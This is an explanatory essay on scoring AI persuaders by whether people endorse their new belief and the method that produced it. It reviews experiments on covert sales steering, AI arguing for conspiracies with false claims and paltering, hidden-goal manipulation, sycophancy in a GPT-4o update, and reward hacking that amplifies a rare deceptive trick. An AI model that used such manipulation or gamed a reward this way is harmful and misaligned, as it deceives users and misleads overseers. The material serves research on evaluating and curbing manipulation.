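# Combining belief endorsement and method endorsement into one score for AI persuaders

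## The two ratings and why someone would want one score

AI systems can change what people believe by talking with them, and researchers usually judge such a system by how much it changes their beliefs. People whose minds have changed can also say whether they stand by the belief they now hold (*belief endorsement*) and whether they approve of how the system persuaded them (*method endorsement*). Anyone who wants to compare persuasive systems by these two ratings, or train one on them, has to decide how to combine them into a single score. No published experiment appears to have collected both ratings and trained a system on the combination, so researchers can only infer the effects of such training, partly from experiments on persuasion and partly from training on other kinds of reward.

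Suppose a mother tells a chatbot on a clinic's website that she thinks her twelve-year-old daughter is too young for the HPV vaccine, which protects against the virus behind most cervical cancers. The chatbot argues for fifteen minutes that the vaccine works best when given years before any contact with the virus, and by the end she thinks her daughter should have it this month. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) is a randomized clinical trial that studies conversations of this kind and parents' intentions to vaccinate against HPV.

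A week later, the clinic tells the mother the chatbot's goal and which techniques it used, then asks her the two questions. The numbers below are illustrative and use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | What happened | Belief | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both endorsed | The chatbot stated its aim at the start and cited real studies. She has looked two of them up and still agrees. | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the belief | The chatbot told her about a patient of the clinic who died at thirty-one. No such patient existed. Her own doctor recommends the vaccine, so she is glad of the decision and furious about the story. | 0.9 | 0.2 |
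| Only the method | The chatbot was open and accurate. Her doctor has since found an allergy nobody knew about and advises against the vaccine. | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Neither | The chatbot invented the patient, and the doctor advises against the vaccine. | 0.2 | 0.2 |

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) allows for the method-only case, even though it may look contrived. Appealing to someone's reason is usually an acceptable process, but it can still end in harm when an important piece of information is missing. A plain average gives both mixed cases 0.55, and much of the argument over formulas is about whether the two cases should get the same score.

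Here, a *persuader* is an AI system whose conversation changes, or is meant to change, what a person believes. Belief endorsement, written B, is how far a person, on reflection, stands by the belief they hold after the conversation. Method endorsement, written M, is how far they approve of the way the persuader changed their mind. *Disclosure*, or a debrief, means telling the person after the conversation what the persuader was aiming at and which techniques it used. M depends heavily on disclosure, because a mother who never learns that the dead patient was invented can't take that into account when she rates the method.

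Belief change is the difference between a person's agreement ratings before and after the conversation, and neither B nor the method rating measures it. If the mother's agreement with vaccinating now goes from 20 to 75 on a 100-point scale, the change is 55 points in every row of the table. B can also be high when no belief has changed. If a parent always favored the vaccine and fully endorses that view, a persuader that only chatted with her about the weather would get a B of 1. B is therefore evidence about a persuader only alongside a record of which beliefs the persuader changed.

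The large experiments measure belief change, and AI systems are now very good at producing it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated a British policy stance from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI or a human arguing for it, and rated it again. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had paid preparation time and cash bonuses. They moved people 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

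The same experiments show why belief change cannot stand in for either rating. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This drop measures how long the change lasted but not B, since a person can forget an argument without ever rejecting it. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up also had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of its claims that were false, so an M collected without disclosure would probably not reflect those false claims.

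These effects come from people who signed up for a study and sat through a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever an opening came up. Views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation, and the subject never came up for 40% of the covert group. This suggests that the main concern is persuaders that get people into a real conversation on their topic, as the clinic's chatbot does. Such conversations are also the easiest to follow up with a debrief and two questions.

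### Where the distinction comes from

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) similarly distinguish *meta-preferences*, which are about what one's preferences are or should become, from *preference-change preferences*, which are about the process that forms them. Someone may want to enjoy running and still object to being hypnotized into enjoying it. Franklin and colleagues argue that a preference can satisfy a person's meta-preferences and still have been formed in a wrong way, because "the ends do not always justify the means". They draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that people who are unaware of a subliminal influence cannot correctly understand why they have the preference it gave them.

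B corresponds roughly to the meta-preference and M to the preference-change preference, but the fit is loose because evidence bears on beliefs in a way that it doesn't bear on a taste for running. The mother might wish she could go on believing that waiting is safe, but that wish doesn't affect B. There is still some reason to apply the idea to beliefs. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, note that researchers often use "preferences" to include beliefs about the world, so the debate on manipulating preferences is often already about beliefs. They also cross preferences with meta-preferences in a two-by-two table, where a film that someone enjoys but wishes they didn't is a "guilty pleasure". They propose that the system ask permission before changing a preference, whereas M comes after the change.

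The words "on reflection" in the definition of B raise a difficulty that Franklin and colleagues also saw, which is that choosing the conditions for reflection is itself a meta-preference. Philosophers and economists often say that a person's true preferences are those they would have with full information, no pressure and enough time to think, but some people trust what they feel in the heat of the moment more. How long to wait before asking for B, and how much to tell the person first, are therefore not neutral choices.

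For beliefs, the nearest thing to an official definition connects the two ratings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of a summit of governments, describes rational persuasion as influence through honest and rational arguments, so that people "authentically endorse their new beliefs". It describes manipulation as influence in pursuit of a goal without the person's full awareness or understanding. The definition of rational persuasion sets one condition on the arguments and another on the result, and the table above shows how either can fail alone. The report adds that researchers disagree about where one ends and the other begins in practice.

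Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models includes a rule of thumb close to M. If Claude expects that a person would be upset to learn how it was influencing them, that is "a red flag for manipulation". Claude has to predict this reaction, whereas M is the reaction the person reports.

Google DeepMind has measured method and effect separately, though without asking people whether they endorse either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people on public policy, finance and health. The model had a hidden goal in two conditions, and in one of them it was also told to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. On public policy, an AI judge found such techniques in 30.3% of replies with that instruction and 8.8% without it, but the two conditions did not differ significantly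 in their effect on people. On health, where people chose between two fictitious supplements, the model reversed more people's preferences when it had the instruction. At least on some subjects, then, how often a system manipulates is a poor guide to how much it influences people.

Experimenters can also hold the belief fixed and vary only the method. *Just the Facts* (2026) tests AI conversations meant to counter conspiracy beliefs. One version of the AI must persuade without evidence or rational argument, and another is told to inform rather than persuade. In another condition, participants know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds. A study like this could add the two ratings with few changes.

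### Why one number

Two ratings carry more information than one, and a team that only wants to describe a persuader can publish both. Ranking two persuaders needs no formula if one of them leads on both ratings, but it is harder otherwise. Suppose one persuader averages 0.85 on belief endorsement (B) and 0.50 on method endorsement (M), and another averages 0.65 and 0.75. Any ranking of these two implies some rate of exchange between B and M, even if nobody has written it down.

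A release decision has the same problem, since it has to be yes or no. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one that went wrong, the launch of an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Test users liked the new version and the formal evaluations generally looked good, but some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it, found that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it within days. The people who decided to launch it had weighed users' approval against testers' unease without a formula for doing so.

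The need for a single score is strongest in training. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each reply a number, called the *reward*, and the training software adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward can combine several signals. OpenAI says its signals have to cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply, among other things, and that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. For a persuader, the reward would go to a whole conversation, with B and M as two of the signals. If one conversation earns 0.9 on B and 0.2 on M, and another earns 0.6 and 0.7, the training software has to favor one over the other, so it needs a way to rank them.

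*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure, or while damaging it. The GPT-4o episode looks like a mild case. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that training on human feedback may reward a model for manipulating users.

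B and M are human feedback too, so the warning applies to them. A persuader might raise M by flattering people, or B by making them reluctant to admit a mistake. Ashton and Franklin describe a deeper version of the problem for recommender systems, in which a system that had to respect people's meta-preferences could still achieve its objective by changing those meta-preferences.

### The same formula as a test and as a reward

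The same formula may have to meet different requirements as an evaluation score and as a training reward. Suppose a persuader behaves honestly in 999 of 1,000 conversations, and each of these scores 0.60 and deserves it. In the other, it uses a trick that scores 0.95 but deserves 0.10. The flaw hardly matters to someone comparing systems, because it puts the average score less than 0.001 above the true value.

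In a simple model of training with the score as the reward, each round multiplies the odds of the trick, relative to honest conversation, by *e* raised to one tenth of the difference in reward. The difference is 0.35, so the factor is *e*^0.035, or about 1.036. After 200 rounds, the odds have grown by a factor of *e*^7, or roughly 1,100, and the trick appears in about 52% of conversations. The average score has risen from 0.60 to 0.78, but the average true value has fallen from 0.60 to 0.34.

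Real training is messier than this, and the speed depends on figures chosen for illustration, but the trick will still become more common as long as it outscores honest conversation and turns up now and then. Training favors whatever scores highest, so it finds the cases where the formula gives too high a score, however rare they were at the start. A formula that is right on average may therefore be good enough for comparing finished systems and still be a bad reward. Evaluations start to have the same problem once developers build to them. A company that trains fifty candidate models and releases the one with the best score is also searching for high scores, though far less thoroughly than training does.

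## Collecting ratings that can be combined

The clinic needs to ask its questions in a set order to get two ratings it can combine. A parent rates the belief, talks with the chatbot, and rates the belief again. The clinic then debriefs her before asking for her belief endorsement (B) and method endorsement (M).

No published study appears to follow every step. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) came closest. In that study, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice while it secretly steered them toward a harmful goal, such as risky investments for someone who asked about managing money. About half saw live warnings about its tactics. Everyone rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation and then rated the advice. After learning the hidden goal, they rated the advice again, including whether they still planned to act on it, but they did not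 rate the belief again. The study therefore measured something like M before and after the disclosure, but only a rough stand-in for B.

A clinic that skips the first belief rating and only asks parents afterwards whether they changed their minds may well miss those whom its chatbot put off. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) measured change by asking afterwards, and no participant reported a decrease. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) collected ratings before and after in a fact-checking task, and found that people moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of cases. The tasks differ, so the way change was measured may not fully explain the difference in results.

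*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) used a slider from 0 to 100 instead of a short agree–disagree scale because a slider picks up small shifts and fewer people get stuck at the ends. The study also measured how confident people were in each rating, as did Smith and colleagues, who found that confidence rose by about 11 points with or without warnings. A parent can therefore keep her agreement at 20 while becoming more confident in her view, and the agreement rating alone would show no change.

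### Wording

Suppose the clinic asks "How happy are you with where the conversation left you?" and "How happy are you with the way the chatbot talked with you?" Parents answer both according to how much they enjoyed the chat, so both questions measure general satisfaction. The mother who is glad of her decision but furious about the invented patient has no way to report both feelings. This problem is easy to overlook because, if B and M always match, averaging them, multiplying them and taking the lower one all rank conversations in the same order, and the choice of formula seems not to matter.

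Better wordings name the belief and tell people what to leave aside:

- **B:** "Just after the chat, you put your agreement with 'My daughter should have the HPV vaccine this month' at 75 out of 100. Leaving aside how the chatbot behaved, how far do you stand by that view today?"
- **M:** "Leaving aside what you now think about the vaccine, how far do you approve of the way the chatbot tried to change your mind?"

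The B question quotes her earlier rating because after the disclosure she might return to her old view that her daughter should wait. If the clinic then asked how far she stands by what she believes now, she could truthfully answer 100, and the chatbot would get a full score for a belief she no longer holds. But parents who see their earlier rating may defend it just to look consistent. To test for this, the clinic could show the rating to a random half of parents and compare their answers with the other half's.

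A single question can also mix the two ratings. After the reveal, Smith and colleagues asked people whether it had changed their opinion about "the agent and/or the information". Someone who now distrusts the chatbot but still believes what it told her would answer yes, and so would someone who has dropped the belief.

For M, researchers can borrow from existing questionnaires. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Three of its items measure how acceptable people found the campaign's approach. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) uses TARES, a set of questions on ethical persuasion that covers, for example, whether the agent was clear about downsides. The clinic should leave out the TARES question about AI persuasion in general, because it isn't about the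 conversation being rated.

Even good items do not fully separate M from agreement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave everyone the same chatbot, yet people who already backed the policy found the approach more acceptable. In their model, the gap between someone who began fully in favor and someone who began fully opposed is 1.44 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to reverse many rankings. Comparing two persuaders on M therefore requires audiences with similar starting views.

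### Timing and order

Since M depends so heavily on disclosure, the score should use the M that people give afterwards. Asking for M before disclosure is also worthwhile, because the drop between the two ratings indicates how much of the approval depended on concealment. Parents may take the repeated question as a hint that their answer should change. The clinic can check for this by asking a random subset of parents only after disclosure.

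In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants repeated a choice instead of a rating. They chose between keeping a book they had picked and taking $1, then chose again after learning which books the chatbot had been promoting. The clinic would get similar evidence about B from whether a parent keeps a vaccination appointment they are free to cancel.

A study that compares people before and after disclosure should vary when the disclosure comes. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) tested a chatbot that adapted to readings from people's bodies, and the disclosure always came at the midpoint of the session. Any difference afterwards could come from the disclosure or from people being further into the session, and only a statistical model can try to separate the two.

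The order of B and M could also matter. If M comes first, the mother may be too angry about the invented patient to think clearly about the vaccine. If B comes first, she may excuse a method that led her to a view she likes. Nobody appears to have tested which effect is larger, so it is best to put the questions on separate pages and randomize their order.

M is easiest to rate while the conversation is fresh, but B is better rated after the mother has had time to look up a study or see her doctor. Beliefs can also fade during that delay. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. A delay also loses some participants. Velez and colleagues paid $10 for their final survey, and 81% of each group responded. If the parents who disliked the chatbot are the most likely to drop out, the average M among those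 who remain will be too high.

The clinic in the example waited a week to disclose anything, so a mother made a medical decision while believing a false story. It would be better to disclose right after the second belief rating, ask for B and M then, and ask for B again a week later.

### Writing the disclosure

Someone other than the persuader should write the disclosure, since a persuader could otherwise win approval by describing its methods favorably. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr quoted the chatbot's instructions word for word, although they did so before the conversation. Quoting the instructions leaves little room for spin, but it doesn't show what the chatbot did in the conversation. The clinic's chatbot, for example, may have invented a patient because of its training rather than its instructions.

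Describing the persuader's actual behavior is harder. Two members of Smith and colleagues' team labeled the tactics in 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). A language model's labels matched theirs hardly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11. So the researchers had the chatbot choose a tactic before each reply and took their labels from its plan. That works for a chatbot built for an experiment, but with a persuader in training, it would again leave the disclosure to the persuader.

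False claims are easier to identify. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI tried to talk people into a conspiracy theory. They then read a warning that it may have used false information and talked with a second AI, which had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions and rebutted each false claim. Afterwards they rated their belief a third time. This is a responsible way to end such a study but a poor way to collect B, because the second AI is also a persuader and B would partly measure its skill. The clinic should list what was false without arguing about the vaccine.

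More detail in a disclosure is not always better. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, gradually revealed a companion chatbot's goals and strategies to 22 adults who had talked with it for a month. Some felt empowered and others disenchanted. If the amount and tone of a disclosure can affect people this much, they could shift M even when the method stays the same. Loaded words such as "manipulative" also tell raters how to judge the method. A fixed template would help, provided that disclosures for honest persuaders follow it too: "We set up this chatbot to encourage HPV vaccination. It cited four studies. All four exist and support what it told you."

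Some people won't take in the disclosure. Of those who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's full version, 79% correctly recalled it. Dropping the rest would leave careful readers, who may differ from everyone else in other ways. The researchers kept everyone in their main comparison.

### A neutral conversation and a common scale

Belief ratings shift even when nobody argues, and some people rate any chatbot generously. The clinic needs a comparison group to measure both effects. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), the 164 people in the control group never talked with an AI, so they could not rate one. Velez and colleagues had their comparison groups chat with an AI about autumn, which let everyone answer the same questions. People rated the openly persuasive conversation 1.28 standard deviations more biased than the autumn chat.

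A neutral group also provides a baseline for B. People endorse most of their own beliefs, so a B of 0.80 after persuasion looks less impressive if parents who talked about autumn rate their own views on the vaccine at 0.85.

Dividing a slider rating by 100, or subtracting 1 from a seven-point rating and dividing by 6, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. This rescaling doesn't make 0.7 on B as good as 0.7 on M. Using the same slider for both helps, with complete rejection at one end, complete endorsement at the other and "neither" in the middle.

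The spread of each rating also affects the combined score. If persuaders' M ranges only from 0.6 to 0.8 while their B ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, a plain average will rank them mostly by B. One remedy is to express each rating in standard deviations from the neutral group's average. This works for a one-off comparison, but the scores change whenever the neutral group does, and a cutoff such as "M must be at least 0.5" no longer corresponds to a fixed answer. The original scale is therefore better for a team that needs a cutoff.

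### People whose belief did not change

The clinic should ask every parent for a method endorsement (M), including parents who kept their old view. A father who realized that the patient was invented and stayed unconvinced can still condemn the attempt to persuade him, and his rating is especially informative. His belief endorsement (B) is a problem, however, because he would be endorsing a view he already held.

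Such people are common. The median belief shift in Shen and colleagues' 1,035 conversations was close to zero. The wobble also makes it harder to decide who counts as changed. Suppose 50% of parents move at least 10 points toward vaccination after the chatbot's arguments and 20% do so after a neutral chat. Roughly two in five of the "changed" parents would probably have moved without the arguments.

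The clinic could exclude parents who didn't change, give them a B of zero, or weight each B by the size of the change. Suppose two chatbots each talk with 100 parents. The cautious one leaves 70 parents unchanged, moves 20 parents by 10 points (B = 0.9) and moves 10 parents by 40 points (B = 0.6). The forceful one leaves 10 parents unchanged, moves 60 parents by 10 points (B = 0.5) and moves 30 parents by 40 points (B = 0.8).

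| Rule for B | Cautious chatbot | Forceful chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Drop unchanged parents | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score them zero | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Weight by size of change | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Dropping people keeps B close to its meaning, but who rates each chatbot then depends on whom it moved. The 30 parents whom the cautious chatbot moved may have been unusually open to good arguments. Velez and colleagues similarly warn that estimates for their own subgroups, which were defined by what people did after treatment began, should not be treated as causal.

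Assigning a zero to people whose beliefs didn't change keeps everyone in the score, but B then mostly measures how many people's beliefs a chatbot changed. A change that a parent endorses at 0.1 would score higher than leaving her belief unchanged, even if her daughter has an allergy and the original belief was right.

Weighting ratings by how far people moved needs no cutoff, since small changes count for little. But people who moved a long way dominate the result. In the example, 30 parents account for two-thirds of the forceful chatbot's total weight. Weighting M the same way would be worse, because people who move less may have more complaints. In *Just the Facts*, among people whose conspiracy belief fell, 22% of those who moved by 20 points or less criticized the AI, compared with 6% of those who moved further.

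The most informative way to compare finished persuaders is to report the share of people who changed (next to the neutral group's share), the average B among those who changed, and the average M among everyone. In training, every conversation needs a B, and the neutral group's average is a more sensible default than zero when the person didn't change. A change would then score higher than no change only if the parent endorsed it more than people usually endorse their existing views.

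### How few ratings everyday use may yield

Most of these choices assume that there are many changed beliefs to ask about. In Velez and colleagues' field experiment, participants assigned to the covert persuader had 92,308 conversations, and the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of them, or roughly 3,100. In those conversations, the sentences naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive chat.

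About 1,150 people in the covert group answered the final survey. Their views shifted by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of one policy question, or about 12 people, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation shifted views by 21 percentage points, or more than 100 of about 510 people. These are net figures, so more people may have changed their answers in one direction or the other. But a team that asked the covert group for B would get over a thousand ratings and couldn't identify the few that concern a belief the chatbot changed. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but canceled it because the effect was so small.

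### Whether one measure can replace another

Because human ratings are this hard to get, substitutes that are easier to collect are attractive. Persuasion studies already use proxies for belief change, including attitude change, intentions, compliance and perceived effectiveness, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025).

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, checked how well such measures agree when computers do the scoring. They adapted nine published tests of persuasiveness and ran them on the same fifteen models. In seven of the tests, another language model plays the person being persuaded. The tasks range from making a text more convincing to persuading a target to hand over money.

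Across the eight reliable tests, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Correcting for noise raised this only to 0.29. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the five frontier models, the average correlation was 0.00.

Refusals explain part of this. The researchers scored a refusal as zero, much as the clinic might score an unchanged belief, and leaving refusals out raised the average correlation to 0.34. The kind of task may also matter. The five tests of honest persuasion agreed fairly well with one another (0.56), while the three tests of manipulation showed almost no agreement with one another (0.03) or with the honest ones (0.06). Eight tests are too few to be sure of this pattern.

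None of these tests collected B or M from people, so the study can't show how closely the two ratings correlate. Still, its results make it risky to substitute one measure for another just because both are called persuasion. Shen and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared automated scores with real people's belief shifts. Scores for manipulation and ethics had almost no correlation with the size of the shift (between −0.05 and 0.04), and a general persuasiveness score had a correlation of only 0.14.

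A language model that reads transcripts might still learn to predict M. To find out, a team would have to compare the model's predictions with ratings from people who have read the disclosure, and repeat the comparison for each new persuader.

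## What experiments show when people learn how they were persuaded

The mother who is glad of her decision but furious about the invented patient would give the clinic's chatbot a high belief endorsement (B) and a low method endorsement (M). It matters how many people are in her position, because the choice of formula makes little difference if the two ratings nearly always agree. Nobody has counted such people directly, but several recent studies measure something close to B or M, and three do so both before and after telling people how an AI tried to influence them.

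### Keeping a book after learning about the sales pitch

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book to receive from a catalog based on lists of the decade's best books. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the displayed titles as sponsored and promoted them in one of five ways. Participants chose between their book and $1 both before and after learning the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored.

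| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book at first | Of those, gave it up after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 133 of 402 | 10 (8%) |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 122 of 403 | 14 (11%) |
| Chatbot covertly pushing sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% | 152 of 404 | 26 (17%) |
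| Chatbot pushing them with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 155 of 400 | 23 (15%) |
| Chatbot pushing them while trying to avoid suspicion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 154 of 403 | 24 (16%) |

The covert chatbot got nearly three times as many people to choose a sponsored book as the search page did, and fewer than a quarter of its users noticed any bias. After disclosure, the share of its users who kept their book fell by about 5 points, from 37.6% to 32.4%. For the search page, the share fell by 1.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

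The five-point drop understates the reaction, because most people had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Of the 152 people who had kept the book, 26 (17%) now gave it up. Five others swapped their dollar for the book, so the number of people with the book fell by 14% overall.

The 17% figure may be too low for the people the chatbot actually steered, because the 152 probably include many whose book was not sponsored and who had less reason to reconsider. If sponsored books were as common among the 152 as among all the chatbot's users, about 93 people had kept one. If all 26 people who switched were among those 93, the rate was 28%. But some people also switched after using the search page or the neutral chatbot, so the covert sales pitch can't explain every reversal.

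On any of these readings, most people stood by a choice they had made while being secretly steered. Keeping the book is a reasonable stand-in for B because it costs the person a dollar, but it is an easy test to pass. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the researchers offered $2, so few people can have valued their book at much more than that. The researchers also picked the sponsored titles at random from a well-regarded list, so learning that a book was sponsored gave people no reason to think it was worse than the others. The mother has far more at stake, and an undisclosed goal could conflict with her daughter's interests.

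The researchers did not ask anyone to endorse the steering, so the experiment has no measure of method endorsement (M) after disclosure. The only rough measure comes from before disclosure, when people rated their overall experience from 1 to 5. The average was 4.16 for both the neutral chatbot and the covert one. If M had been collected at that point, it would probably have been no lower for the hidden sales pitch than for neutral advice.

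The debrief might not have been detailed enough for a good M rating anyway. The covert chatbot rarely made claims that contradicted the catalog. It praised sponsored books, tied them to the reader's tastes, and gave other books caveats or flat descriptions. Choosing a sponsored book was more closely associated with the chatbot playing down the alternatives than with its praise. A reader who learns only which books were sponsored could object to the motive, but wouldn't know that the chatbot had undersold the other four books on the screen.

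The three chatbots that pushed sponsored books differed greatly in how open they were, yet the share of people keeping their book fell by 5.0 to 5.2 points for each. People would probably approve more of a chatbot that labeled its sponsored books than of one that tried to avoid suspicion. If so, the two chatbots would differ on M but not on the share of people keeping their book, which stands in for B here. But each figure depends on about two dozen people who switched, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

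### When the belief depended on false claims

A debrief can remove the support for a belief, though it doesn't change how good a book is. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then talked with an AI that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1.

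People rated the AI right after the conversation, before any disclosure. They gave the AI arguing for the conspiracy higher scores than the one arguing against it, both for new information (6.15 vs. 5.14 out of 10) and for the strength of its arguments (4.11 vs. 3.84 out of 5). They also found it more collaborative and no more biased. Yet 26.5% of the claims it made for its side were false, compared with 11.8% for the other AI. In the second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o, the ratings followed the same pattern and the gap in false claims was wider (22.8% vs. 4.5%).

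Two experiments found higher ratings for the less truthful AI, which argued for a conspiracy theory, than for the AI that argued against it. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the first AI affirmed their judgment and the second challenged it. But in their pooled analysis of all four experiments, the combined rating was 0.23 standard deviations higher for the AI that argued against the conspiracy, so the ratings don't consistently favor the less truthful AI.

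Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy then received the kind of correction described earlier, with a written warning and a second AI that rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. One participant who was unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behavior went from 49 to 99 during the conversation and to 10 after the correction.

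Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring B, because people rated the same belief again after learning what had happened. The first two ratings alone would show a large gain for the persuader, but that gain disappeared after disclosure. However, the correction also included arguments against the theory. Retracting the false claims should, on its own, return people's belief roughly to its starting level. Their belief ended up lower, which suggests that the second AI persuaded them too, or that they doubted the theory more because they had been lied to about it.

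The fourth experiment is slightly more informative because both groups went through the correction. Among people who had heard the case against the conspiracy, the drop in belief persisted. This suggests that a correction doesn't simply undo whatever the first AI achieved, although an AI instructed to rebut false claims probably had less to rebut in these conversations.

The same experiment, with 1,272 people and four newer models, included another possible stand-in for B. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the conspiracy, it raised belief by 23.2 points, but the share of people who would publicly post in favor rose by only 8.8 points, just short of statistical significance. When the four models argued against the conspiracy, the share who would post against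 it rose by 22.2 points on average. People may say that a theory is likely to be true without being ready to endorse it. Or they may just be worried about their reputation, so unwillingness to post doesn't necessarily mean a low B.

Correcting only false claims can also miss misleading uses of true ones. In the third experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for the conspiracy fell to 5.9%, but the AI still raised belief by 4.6 points. It could mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which the researchers call *paltering*. A debrief that listed only false statements would include little from such a conversation, so both B and M could come out too high.

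Costello and colleagues did not ask people to rate the first AI again after the correction, so their experiments measure whether beliefs changed after disclosure, but not whether approval of the method did.

### Advice people still planned to follow

Smith and colleagues tracked people's opinion of a chatbot's advice. About half of the participants saw live warnings that highlighted the manipulative wording, named the tactic and described the hidden incentive. Belief moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's harmful goal without the warnings and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%.

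That is a strong effect, but it concerns people who learned about the manipulation while they could still resist it. It doesn't tell us whether someone who has already changed their mind would stand by the new belief. The ratings of the advice are more useful for that question. Everyone rated the advice on scales from 1 to 7, before and after learning what the hidden incentive was and that the manipulation was intentional.

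| Rating of the advice | No warnings: before | No warnings: after | Live warnings: before | Live warnings: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Plan to act on at least some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

The ratings of bias and balance are closest to M because they concern how the chatbot presented its case, and the plan to act is closest to B. Among people who had seen no warnings, perceived bias rose by 0.98 points after disclosure and the plan to act fell by 0.61. On a scale from 0 to 1, those changes are 0.16 and 0.10. Learning about the manipulation seems to have changed people's view of the advice more than their plans, though different questions on the same scale are only loosely comparable.

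The live warnings had a similarly uneven effect. Before the disclosure, people who had seen the warnings rated the chatbot 0.85 standard deviations less ethical than people who hadn't, and trusted its intentions 0.84 standard deviations less. Their intention to act on its advice was only 0.52 standard deviations lower.

After disclosure, people in the group without warnings rated their intention to act on the advice slightly below the middle of the scale, on average. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.96, so many people must still have planned to follow some of the advice. That could be reasonable, because the question covered any part of what the chatbot said, and a chatbot that pushes risky investments may also recommend keeping a budget.

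When and how people learn about the manipulation may also matter. By the end, both groups knew about the hidden incentive, but those who had seen live warnings rated the advice less accurate, at 3.15 compared with 3.93. This gap, which is 0.13 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, could come from learning earlier or from seeing more detail. The chatbot followed the same instructions in both groups, so a difference in disclosure could be mistaken for a difference between persuaders.

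The experiment took no belief rating after the disclosure, so it cannot show how many of those 15.3 points would have remained. Smith and colleagues also asked whether the hidden incentive was morally wrong, but left the answers out of their paper. Those answers would have captured only part of M, because someone can object to a persuader's goal and still find its arguments fair, or the reverse.

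### Approval in everyday conversations

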